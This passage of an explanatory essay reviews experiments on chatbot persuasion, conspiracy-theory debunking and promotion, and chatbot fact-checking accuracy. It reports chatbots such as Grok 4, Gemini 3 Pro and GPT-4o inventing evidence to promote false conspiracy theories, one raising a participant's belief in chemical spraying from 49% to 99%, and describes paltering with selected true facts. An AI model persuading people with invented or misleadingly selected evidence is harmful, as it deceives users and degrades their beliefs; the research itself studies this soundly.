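| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers from the tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, read its instructions, see how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's view, and see what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages and made about 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54%. Their persuasiveness rose by about one point, which could be due to chance.

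The researchers then held the AI to human speed and length. Normally its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The restricted AI waited about 92 seconds and wrote about 55 words. Its lead over the coached debaters fell to an estimated 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.6. Because the researchers assigned the restriction at random, this is good evidence that the AI's lead depended on how much it could say and how quickly.

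The restriction also cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. People rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learnt less, and these two ratings fell nearly twice as much as their ratings of enjoyment or feeling understood. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in average effect. The researchers plotted claims on a logarithmic scale, on which going from 5 claims to 10 counts as much as going from 20 to 40, so later claims seem to add less than earlier ones.

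The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. If 1.6 extra claims was a 54% increase, the coached debaters made only about 4.6 claims per conversation, yet they tied with an AI that made about 12. They may have chosen better claims or put them more convincingly. Besides changing the number of claims, the restriction made messages slower and shorter, which gives people more time to think of objections.

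In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations by about 21 pence, and one with a canvasser by about 7 pence. The AI's advantage therefore extends beyond on-screen ratings to donations, but a donation of a few pence is weak evidence of how people judge factual claims.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted people from the first three experiments, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level the researchers could not detect.

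Some conditions favoured the AI. To keep out AI-written text, the researchers stopped the human persuaders from pasting prepared material or typing while they waited for a reply. The persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to, and a friend or doctor might do better. The participants were paid volunteers whose conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) cautions that real-world effects may depend on whether people are willing to sustain such demanding conversations, and few everyday messages to chatbots involve political argument.

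### Does persuasion cost accuracy?

A chatbot that makes 37 claims can inform or misinform someone a great deal, depending on how many of them are true. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a version of GPT-4o with web search scored 466,769 claims from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). The average score was 77, and 81% of the claims scored above 50, the study's threshold for counting a claim as accurate. The model's scores correlated at 0.84 with those of two human fact-checkers, but the fact-checkers saw only messages from one version of GPT-4o, so the scores for other models' claims are less certain.

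The most persuasive models became less accurate when they had instructions to use facts:

| Model | Accurate claims when told to use facts | Accurate claims under other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

GPT-4.5's accuracy varied so much between experiments that the drop within each experiment is more informative than the accuracy level itself. Newer models were not always more accurate. In the second experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about 13 percentage points more than for GPT-3.5, which was over two years older. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

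To see what a chatbot built for maximum persuasion might do, the researchers picked the 500 conversations they predicted would be most persuasive. These conversations moved people by 15.9 points and contained an average of 22.5 claims, 30% of them inaccurate. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. The 500 conversations therefore had roughly seven inaccurate claims each instead of one, but also about 16 accurate claims instead of five.

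LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) calls this a trade-off between persuasion and accuracy. It could arise because false claims persuade better than true ones, since a model can invent a statistic that fits the argument perfectly. Or the errors might come from having to produce so many facts. A model may have only a few solid facts about the effects of a congestion charge, and if it has to keep producing more, the rest may be guesses.

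The evidence suggests that inaccuracy is a by-product of making chatbots more persuasive, rather than a reason they persuade. In one condition, the researchers told Llama3.1-405B to use made-up information. Its share of inaccurate claims was 2.5 percentage points higher than under the ordinary factual instruction, but it was no more persuasive. This was a weak test because the increase was so small. The researchers also compared all the versions of the chatbot and found that, for a given total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive.

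In the comparison with human experts, too, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and the total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate ones. False claims were apparently about as persuasive as true ones. If so, a reward model that selects replies only for persuasiveness will favour those with more claims, whether or not the claims are true.

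These data can't establish that producing more claims causes the errors. An instruction to use evidence may also lead a model to give precise figures, which are easier to get wrong than general statements. To settle the question, researchers would have to randomly assign the number of claims and the share of false ones, independently of each other.

Even if making more claims causes errors, developers can probably reduce them without making a chatbot less persuasive. Training models to imitate successful conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points and left persuasiveness about the same. In the comparison with experts, some AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate.

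### What volume does to judgment

A reader can't check claims as fast as a chatbot makes them. The unrestricted AI in the comparison with experts made nearly six claims per reply. If checking one claim takes two minutes, checking all 37 from a 14-minute conversation would take 74 minutes.

People who didn't check the claims were poor at noticing errors. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, people were barely more likely to feel that a persuader had lied or made things up when a larger share of the persuader's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were also linked as strongly as accurate ones to people feeling they had learnt a lot.

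Making more claims might persuade people more for several reasons, which these experiments can't separate. Each claim might add a little weight to the argument. A longer list might also be more likely to include the one point that matters to a particular person, which would partly have the same effect as tailoring. Or, unlike in the first two cases, people might treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing each one.

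A defender of chatbots can reply that good judges respond to relevant facts. Evidence moved participants more than stories or appeals to their moral values did, which seems a sign of good judgment. Someone who opposed a congestion charge because they believed it would ruin local shops should reconsider after hearing that shops' takings rose in several cities that introduced one. They would be judging worse if they changed their mind less readily when a chatbot offered more good evidence.

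The reply is right when the facts are true, independent and fairly chosen. Suppose a reader is 50% sure that a congestion charge would help local shops, and a chatbot gives her eight facts in favour, each of which should double the odds on its own. If the facts are independent, together they should multiply the odds by 2⁸ = 256 and make her 99.6% sure. If all eight come from just two surveys, and each survey justifies only one doubling, the odds should rise fourfold and make her 80% sure. A fluent list gives her little indication of whether the facts are independent.

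She can find some errors without checking every claim. If 30% of a chatbot's claims are inaccurate, as in the most persuasive conversations, she has about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one error by checking three claims at random. Finding one would give her good reason to trust the rest less.

She can't find out what the chatbot left out by checking the facts it gave her. In both studies, the chatbot had instructions to defend one position, so it argued for that position whatever the overall evidence showed. The number of facts is a guide to the strength of a case only if the chatbot would have found fewer for a weaker one. If it could have produced just as many to show that the charge would harm local shops, she can't judge which side is right from the length of its list.

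## Whether factual argument favours true claims over false ones

A chatbot can produce a persuasive list of facts for either side of a dispute. Whether this improves people's beliefs depends partly on whether arguments for true claims persuade more than equally skilled arguments for false ones. The most direct tests are experiments in which researchers had chatbots argue for and against conspiracy theories. Most chatbots that were allowed to invent evidence moved beliefs about as far in either direction. When researchers told a chatbot to use only accurate claims, the true side gained a clear advantage.

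### Talking believers out of a theory

The early experiments tested only debunking, arguing against a false claim that a person believes or is unsure about. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Some discussed the theory with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that had been given their stated reasons for believing it and told to change their minds. The control group discussed an unrelated topic with the same model. After three rounds, belief in the first group had fallen more than in the control group, by 16.8 points on a scale from 0 to 100 in the first experiment and by 12.3 points in the second.

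The researchers asked the first group again ten days and two months later and found no significant recovery in belief. Belief fell by 10.6 points among people who thought that fraud had decided the 2020 US election, and by 5.8 points among those who called their theory extremely important to them. These falls are hard to reconcile with psychologists' common explanation that conspiracy beliefs meet emotional needs, such as a need for control, because counterevidence would then be nearly useless.

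A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims from a sample of the conversations as true and one as misleading. The experiments therefore showed that mostly accurate arguments can weaken false beliefs, but they provided little evidence about the effect on true beliefs. Only 1.2% of participants named a real conspiracy, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret mind-control experiments. Their belief did not fall significantly, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a fall of up to 39 points or a rise of up to 52.

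*Science*, which had published the article, later issued an expression of concern. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had put extra rows in the public data. In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data with 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. Their summary still reports a fall in belief of about 20% that lasted two months, but the detailed figures above come from the original article and may change slightly. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan says that he and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues extended the approach to antisemitic conspiracy theories,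 which have centuries of prejudice behind them, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues tried to find out which part of the conversation changed people's minds. Their first experiment, with 1,290 believers and GPT-4, varied one feature at a time.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
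|---|---|
| Standard debunking | 10.9 points |
| Chatbot told to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 points |
| Chatbot told to keep its replies short | 13.8 points |
| Participants told it was a debate | 11.9 points |
| Participants told the chatbot would try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade without facts or reasoned argument | 3.8 points |

Only the instruction to avoid facts and reasoned argument clearly weakened the effect. The chatbot given this instruction still told people that their theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. For example, it might ask someone who thought the US government had planned the 9/11 attacks to consider the victims and first responders. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

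The second experiment used GPT-5.2 and 903 believers. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard conversation and by 1.4 points after an unrelated chat. A third group read a single message that addressed their own theory and could not reply. This message had an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect (plausible range 58% to just over 100%), so most of the effect doesn't require back-and-forth.

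Deference to a machine doesn't explain the result either. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, the conversations still reduced belief when participants thought the chatbot was human. In a pooled analysis by Costello and colleagues, belief fell 10.7 points more among people with fairly low trust in AI than in the control group.

The comparisons in the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 to 7 points or more, which is over half the standard effect. If warning people about the chatbot's aim had cut its influence by a quarter, the researchers would probably have missed the reduction. The instruction to avoid facts removed source citations, precise figures and logical rebuttals together, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered most.

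Most participants still believed their theory afterwards. Average belief after the standard conversation was 69.6 in the first experiment and 65.9 in the second, on a scale where 50 means uncertain. Among those who started above 50, 16.5% and 23.1% respectively ended below it. These people moved towards the truth, but the typical participant went from strong to weaker belief.

### When few facts exist yet

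*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested debunking by Google's Gemini within days of two events, the shooting at Donald Trump's rally in July 2024 and the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. There was much less to cite than for old theories such as the faked moon landing, which have decades of published rebuttals. The experiments included 472 and 1,042 people with conspiratorial views of the event.

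When people discussed their own theories about the Trump shooting with Gemini, their belief in those theories fell by 7.0 points more than in the control group. For theories about Kirk's death, the difference was 7.5 points. Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, so Gemini relied less on facts than chatbots had with older theories. It more often urged people to wait for evidence and use credible sources. It also made mistakes, including wrongly claiming in 34 conversations about Kirk's death that he had not been murdered.

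Reminding someone that the evidence is thin is reasonable when it is, but it would also weaken a suspicion that later turned out to be correct. These experiments therefore show that chatbots can reduce premature certainty, which is different from distinguishing true theories from false ones.

The effects on theories that the conversations didn't cover raise the same problem. In the 2024 experiments, average belief in 15 other false theories fell by 3.1 points and was still 2.5 points lower after two months. People who had theories debunked by Gemini after the attempt on Trump's life at a rally were less likely to believe, two months later, that powerful people would hide the truth about a second attempt. However, debunking theories about Kirk's death had no significant effect on beliefs about a church shooting in Michigan shortly afterwards. Belief in other popular theories appeared to fall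 by 3.3 points, but the drop was not significant after the researchers adjusted for who had returned to the study.

Even a reliable fall of this kind could come from general scepticism rather than better discernment.

### Arguing for the theory

In four experiments reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers kept only people who rated it between 25 and 75. The researchers then randomly assigned a chatbot to argue for or against the theory. About 91% of the theories were false, according to an automated fact-check. In three of the experiments, the chatbots were allowed to invent evidence whichever side they argued.

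| Chatbot | Change in belief after arguing for the theory | Change in belief after arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with almost no safeguards | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| GPT-4o as sold to the public | +11.9 points | −12.9 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 points | −17.1 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 points | −25.3 points |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 points | −18.5 points |

For both versions of GPT-4o, the difference in size between the effects of promoting and debunking the theory could easily be due to chance. The public version's safeguards made little difference, since it argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to. The other models' results varied, but none shows a consistent advantage for the true side. There was no control group, though earlier experiments found almost no change after unrelated chats.

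One participant was 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o supported the idea with invented evidence, the participant was 99% sure.

Participants also rated the misleading chatbot more highly on several measures. In the first experiment, they gave its arguments 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for the debunking chatbot, and said it told them more that was new to them. Their trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after they talked to the misleading chatbot and by 0.37 after they talked to the debunking one. They rated the two chatbots as about equally unbiased. The misleading chatbot may have seemed more agreeable because it supported an idea that participants already found partly credible.

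#### Correction and large changes

Everyone who had heard the case for a theory then read a notice that the chatbot might have misled them and talked to a second chatbot, which rebutted the first one's false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. The participant who had become 99% sure about the chemicals ended at 10%. This shows that the new beliefs could be changed, but the correction came immediately, with an explicit warning and a full record of what the first chatbot had written, advantages that someone misled at home would usually lack.

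In the fourth experiment, people who had heard the case against their theory also received a correction of any false claims the chatbot had made. Their belief in the theory stayed low even after the correction, so they were not simply adopting whatever the latest chatbot told them.

Debunking also produced very large changes more often. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Promotion more often produced a small rise, which suggests it persuaded many people that a theory might have some truth to it. Part of the gap may come from the scale, since the average starting belief was 55. Someone who starts at 70, for example, has room to fall by 40 points but not to rise by more than 30.

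#### What people would share

In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share each one. After debunking, the proportion who would share a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would share one against it rose by 22.2. The proportion who would share a supporting post rose by 8.8 points when Claude argued for the theory and by 8.5 when Grok did, but neither rise was statistically significant.

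This gap is the strongest sign of a truth advantage in chatbots that could invent evidence. The researchers suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because sharing false claims can damage their reputation. The gap also appeared among people whose private beliefs had not moved toward the chatbot's position. But the posts were imaginary, and a false belief can affect someone's vote or medical decisions even if they never post about it.

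### Why an accuracy instruction helps the true side

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues no longer allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Debunking still lowered belief by 11.0 points, about as much as before. Promotion raised belief by only 4.6 points, down from 11.9. An automated fact-checker classed 5.9% of the promoting chatbot's supporting claims as false, compared with 22.8% in the second experiment.

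The instruction hardly affected debunking because a chatbot arguing against a false theory can usually find enough accurate facts. A chatbot arguing for a false theory has to leave out its best invented evidence, and the facts it looks up may contradict its case. GPT-4o failed to promote the theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and often argued against it instead. Belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in those conversations.

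The published averages make it possible to estimate what happened in the remaining 85.2%. If x is the average rise there, then:

0.852x − 0.148 × 14.4 = 4.55, so x ≈ 7.8 points

The overall effect of promotion fell by about 7.3 points between the second and third experiments. Slightly more than half of the drop came from the chatbot making a weaker case, and the rest from it failing to argue for the theory at all. The split is approximate because GPT-4o probably kept promoting the theories with the most true facts to support them.

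The researchers treat this experiment as exploratory because they did not register it separately in advance. It also tested only one model. An instruction like this protects people only if whoever sets up the chatbot includes it, and someone who wants to spread a conspiracy theory would leave it out.

Built-in safeguards don't have this weakness, and GPT-5.2's results show that they can work. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5.2 had the same permission to invent evidence as the other models, but when instructed to argue for the theory, it did so in only 21.4% of conversations. It argued against the theory in 62.5% and refused outright in 15.6%. As a result, among people assigned to hear the case for their theory, belief in it fell by an average of 14.0 points.

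In those conversations, 3.6% of GPT-5.2's claims were false, compared with 40.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, 82.1% for Grok 4 and 88.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. All four were among the most capable models at the time of the experiment, so the difference probably reflects how developers trained the models more than their factual knowledge.

### Good evidence, or what looks like evidence

These results fit two accounts of how people respond to factual argument. In the hopeful one, people respond to the quality of evidence, so the side with better evidence tends to win. In the other, people respond to anything that looks like evidence, so the outcome depends on whether the speaker is honest.

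The debunking experiments can't show which of these accounts is right. Taking away a chatbot's facts removes both the evidence and the appearance of evidence, so it should persuade less under either account. The experiments where chatbots could lie are more informative. The public version of GPT-4o used false claims about five times as often when promoting a theory as when debunking one (22.8% compared with 4.5%), yet it changed people's beliefs by about as much in either direction. Grok 4 raised belief by 20.9 points even though most of its claims were false.

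Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims about political issues were about as persuasive as accurate ones. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, so their trust did not help them follow the better evidence.

A defender of the hopeful account could reply that the promoting chatbot had the advantage of novelty. Participants had probably heard the official explanation before, and they rated the promoting chatbot's information as newer. A reasonable person gives more weight to new evidence than to a repeated argument, so novelty could have hidden an advantage for true claims. The larger number of dramatic changes after debunking and the sharing results also suggest that true claims have an advantage.

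The results still favour the view that people are persuaded by arguments that appear factual, whether or not they are true. People respond to facts and reasons, so a chatbot that gives none persuades them very little, but they are poor at noticing when the facts are invented. True claims had the clearest advantage in belief when the chatbot had to be accurate. This was mostly because false theories have fewer true facts to support them, so an accurate chatbot had less to say in their favour.

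Nearly all the conspiracy theories in the experiments were false, so the true side was almost always the official one. The experiments therefore leave open whether an accurate chatbot moves people towards the truth or merely towards the official account. Researchers would need to include many real conspiracies to find out.

#### Accurate facts and false conclusions

The accuracy instruction reduced the effect of promotion, but belief still rose by 4.6 points, mostly because of true statements. In the first two experiments, Costello and colleagues also looked at the quarter of promoting conversations with the most accurate claims. In these, belief rose by 10.7 and 11.5 points, not much less than average.

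Paltering is using true statements to create a false impression. A chatbot arguing that the government secretly sprays its citizens with chemicals could mention that the CIA ran MK Ultra and that officials kept it secret. Both statements are true, but neither shows that anyone is spraying chemicals today. Checking each statement would not reveal the problem, just as it would not have for the simulated user who heard only true but selected facts about vaccines.

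An instruction to be accurate therefore has to cover the conclusion as well as the individual claims. GPT-5.2 came closer to this than GPT-4o because it usually refused to defend the theory at all.

### How many facts, or which ones

The results on length in *Just the Facts* seem to conflict with those of the political experiments, where chatbots that made more claims persuaded people more. Telling the chatbot to be brief cut its output from 1,226 to 588 words per conversation, but belief fell at least as much as it did without that instruction.

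The brief version of the chatbot used less than half as many words as the standard version but made only about a third fewer claims (17.7 per conversation instead of 26.2). It mostly dropped friendly remarks and attempts to find common ground. It made about 30 claims per 1,000 words, compared with 21 in the standard version.

A cut of that size might not matter much. Hackenburg and colleagues' restriction reduced the AI's claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation and removed its lead of about 4 points over coached debaters. On the logarithmic scale that fitted their data, going from 26.2 claims to 17.7 is only about a third as large a step:

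ln(26.2 ÷ 17.7) ÷ ln(37 ÷ 12) ≈ 0.35

If the same relationship held for conspiracy beliefs, brevity would lead to a loss of about 0.35 × 4.1 = 1.4 points. The estimate in *Just the Facts* is consistent with a loss of up to 1.5 points, so the two findings are only just compatible. The comparison is rough because the studies covered different subjects and the restriction also made the AI slower.

The relevance of each fact may also matter more for conspiracy theories than for policies. A policy such as a congestion charge has many possible advantages, and each new fact can add one. Belief in a conspiracy theory often rests on a few details that the believer finds suspicious. Someone who thinks the moon landing was faked because the flag seemed to wave may only need to hear that a rod along the top held it out, and more facts about rockets would not address that reason.

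The experiments on unfolding events support this idea. Costello and colleagues had one group talk about cats and dogs and gave another a list of 15 checked facts about the shooting, with citations. Conversations lowered belief more than the list did, by 5.6 points after the Trump shooting and 6.5 points after Kirk's death. By subtraction, the list lowered belief by only about one point more than a chat about pets.

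People also had to exchange at least five messages with the chatbot, whereas they could skim the list. But in *Just the Facts*, one tailored message kept most of the effect of a full conversation, so the need to reply probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Participants in that study who had changed their minds mostly credited facts and logic that addressed their own claims. PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* describes a similar result from a pooled analysis of other debunking studies. Arguments worked better when they dealt with the specific belief that the researchers measured, and with details such as dates and timelines.

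Facts that aren't tailored to the reader can still persuade if there are enough of them. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) reports that a large volume of accurate and balanced information lastingly raised Republicans' confidence in US elections, after earlier attempts with facts had failed. People may have doubts about voting machines, postal ballots or the count, and a long enough list of facts has a good chance of addressing the one a given reader has.

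## Confident answers: gains when the chatbot is right, losses when it is wrong

Most chatbot users simply read the answer and decide whether to believe it. Whether this leaves them better informed depends on how often the answer is right, and on whether they follow right answers more readily than wrong ones. Sycophancy accounts for some wrong answers, but chatbots also make mistakes when the user has expressed no opinion.

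### Why errors sound like correct answers

In late May 2025, journalists asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot who the Pope was. All three named Francis, who had died the month before, and Copilot gave the date of his death in the same reply. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, includes these answers. For the study, 22 public broadcasters asked four chatbots questions about the news.

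People who are unsure of a fact often hesitate or say so. A language model produces "probably" and "certainly" the same way it produces any other word. Encyclopedias and news reports usually state facts without hedging, so an answer in their style can sound equally sure whether it is right or wrong.

Training can also reward guessing. The BBC/EBU study cites OpenAI researchers who trace the problem to the tests that developers use to train and evaluate models. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 20% chance of being right on each of 100 questions, guessing scores about 20 points and produces about 80 false answers, while answering "I don't know" every time scores zero. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, guessing would score about −60, and "I don't know" would be the better answer. The researchers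 suggest changing the tests so that they no longer penalise uncertainty.

Chatbots now try to answer almost every question. In the broadcasters' study they refused 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in an earlier BBC test. Occasionally a chatbot wrongly tells a user that a true claim is false. When a Finnish broadcaster asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini replied that they hadn't been, and that the user might be thinking of a science-fiction film. Two astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days, after their spacecraft malfunctioned.

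These examples show overconfidence but don't measure how well the confidence a model expresses matches its accuracy. DeVerna and colleagues had ChatGPT 3.5 fact-check 40 political headlines, and the results give a rough idea. ChatGPT reached a firm verdict on 25 headlines and was right about 21 of them. The other four were true headlines that it called false. It was unsure about the remaining 15, typically replying that the event was possible but that it had no information about it. Thirteen of those 15 were true. In this set, the chatbot's uncertainty was a good sign that a headline was true, although most readers would take it as a reason to doubt the headline.

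### How often chatbots are wrong

The error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. In the BBC/EBU study, journalists evaluated 2,709 answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave in May and June 2025.

| Type of problem | Answers with a significant problem |
|---|---|
| Sourcing: missing sources, or sources that did not support the answer | 31% |
| Accuracy: wrong facts or incorrect quotations | 20% |
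| Context: too little information for a non-expert to understand the issue | 14% |
| At least one significant problem of any kind | 45% |

For someone checking a claim, the 20% figure for accuracy problems is closer to an error rate than the overall 45%. All four chatbots had significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of their answers. Gemini's overall rate was much higher than the others' mainly because 72% of its answers had significant sourcing problems. The journalists had asked the chatbots to use their own organisation's reporting where possible. Ordinary users rarely do this, and it may have caused some of these problems. The broadcasters also had an interest in the results, because they want more control over how AI companies use their work.

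Results varied widely by subject. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Outdated information often caused mistakes, including on health. Copilot's answer about bird flu used a 2006 BBC article as evidence that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford.

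Chatbots seem to be getting more accurate. Between December 2024 and mid-2025, the share of answers with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25% on the BBC's own questions, even though the BBC used paid versions of some chatbots in the first round and free versions in the second.

Newer chatbots still repeat falsehoods. For its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested 11 of them in January, including ChatGPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini, on ten false claims spreading online. The chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. The test is demanding because it used only false claims about controversial news. It measures how often chatbots repeat current falsehoods, but not how often they wrongly reject true claims.

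Researchers usually judge a chatbot's accuracy on political claims by how often it agrees with professional fact-checkers. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) studied 1.67 million requests for fact-checks on the social network X, where users can tag Perplexity or Grok, the platform's own chatbot, under a post. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%. The fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64.0% of the time, so a chatbot's disagreement with them isn't necessarily an error. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites newer figures from the same project, in which Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker on 57.9% of ratings, almost as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%).

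However, for 13.6% of the posts that both chatbots had rated, one called the post true and the other called it false, so at least one of them must have been wrong each time.

A chatbot is less likely to match a fact-checker's rating when the scale has more labels. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims. Each model had to predict which of six labels the fact-checking site PolitiFact had given a claim. A model can miss the exact label and still be right that a claim is more false than true. The models did better when the researchers gave them selected evidence.

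### When following the chatbot pays

An error rate alone doesn't show whether people gain from using a chatbot. That also depends on how accurate they are without it and how often they adopt its answers. Let a be the probability that the chatbot is right, u the probability that the user would be right alone, and r the probability that the user adopts the chatbot's answer. If the user is equally likely to adopt right and wrong answers, then:

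assisted accuracy = ra + (1 − r)u

Suppose someone would judge 60% of claims correctly on their own but adopts the chatbot's answer 80% of the time. If the chatbot is right about 80% of claims, the person's accuracy rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 76%. If it is right about only 50%, their accuracy falls to 52%.

| | Chatbot right 80% of the time | Chatbot right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| User alone | 60% | 60% |
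| User with chatbot, all claims | 76% | 52% |
| User with chatbot, claims it gets right | 92% | 92% |
| User with chatbot, claims it gets wrong | 12% | 12% |

When the chatbot is wrong about a claim, the person's accuracy falls from 60% to 12%, however accurate the chatbot is overall. A more accurate chatbot gets fewer claims wrong but doesn't make its user any better at spotting the ones it does get wrong.

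The change in accuracy is r(a − u), so a user who follows the chatbot indiscriminately gains only if it is more accurate than they are. Good judgment shows in following right answers more often than wrong ones. Let r₁ be how often the user adopts right answers and r₀ how often they adopt wrong ones:

assisted accuracy = a[r₁ + (1 − r₁)u] + (1 − a)(1 − r₀)u

If the person adopts 90% of the chatbot's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, they still follow the 80%-accurate chatbot 80% of the time. But their accuracy rises from 76% to 84% overall, and from 12% to 36% on the claims the chatbot gets wrong. At the same adoption rates, they would benefit even from the chatbot that is right only half the time, reaching 66% accuracy.

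These examples assume that the user alone would do equally well on the claims the chatbot gets right and those it gets wrong. But claims that are hard for a chatbot are often hard for people too. If the user alone would judge only 30% of the chatbot's missed claims correctly, their accuracy on those claims would fall from 30% to 6%, a smaller loss than from 60% to 12%. The formula also treats unassisted accuracy (u) as fixed, but *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) found that it fell over a month of AI help.

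### Fact-checks written by chatbots

In an early study, first posted in 2023, DeVerna and colleagues found that ChatGPT's fact-checks didn't help people judge headlines. People who saw the fact-checks scored 4.5 percentage points lower on discernment than people who saw only the headlines, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fact-checks written by humans raised discernment by 18.1 points.

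When ChatGPT called a true headline false, belief in that headline fell by 12.8 points. If about half of the participants would otherwise have believed those headlines, roughly a quarter of that half adopted the wrong verdict, far fewer than the 80% in the example above. Belief in the two false headlines that ChatGPT was unsure about also rose by 9.1 points.

ChatGPT's fact-checks nevertheless contained useful information. A participant who rejected every headline ChatGPT called false and believed all the others would have judged 34 of the 40 correctly. But participants had no way of knowing this rule would work, and although ChatGPT identified 18 of the 20 false headlines, it confirmed only three of the 20 true ones. The human fact-checks improved discernment mainly by increasing belief in true headlines, which rose 15.6 points.

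Confirming true claims matters outside the laboratory too. Wack and Warren collected a random 10% of the requests on X in January and February 2026 that asked Grok whether a post was true or correct. Of the 19,042 posts that received a clear verdict, Grok judged 51.4% true. These are Grok's own judgments, but in a sample of them, Perplexity agreed with 84.2% of the "true" verdicts and 79.8% of the "false" ones. Some users were probably mocking the post rather than doubting it, but excluding insincere requests hardly changed the result. A fact-checker that only identifies falsehoods would therefore give no answer on about half of these posts.

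Newer chatbots appear to help more than ChatGPT 3.5 did. In an experiment by Renault and colleagues with 1,592 Americans, AI fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. One likely reason for the improvement is that newer models more often judge true claims correctly, which would raise *a* in the formula. But the two experiments also used different claims and fact-checks, so comparing them can't show how much of the difference was due to better models.

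The chatbot's name affected whether people accepted its verdicts. Democratic and Republican participants reacted differently to fact-checks they knew came from Grok, but not to those they knew came from Perplexity. On X, people who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true of Perplexity. Some people may therefore reject a correct answer because they dislike the chatbot that gave it.

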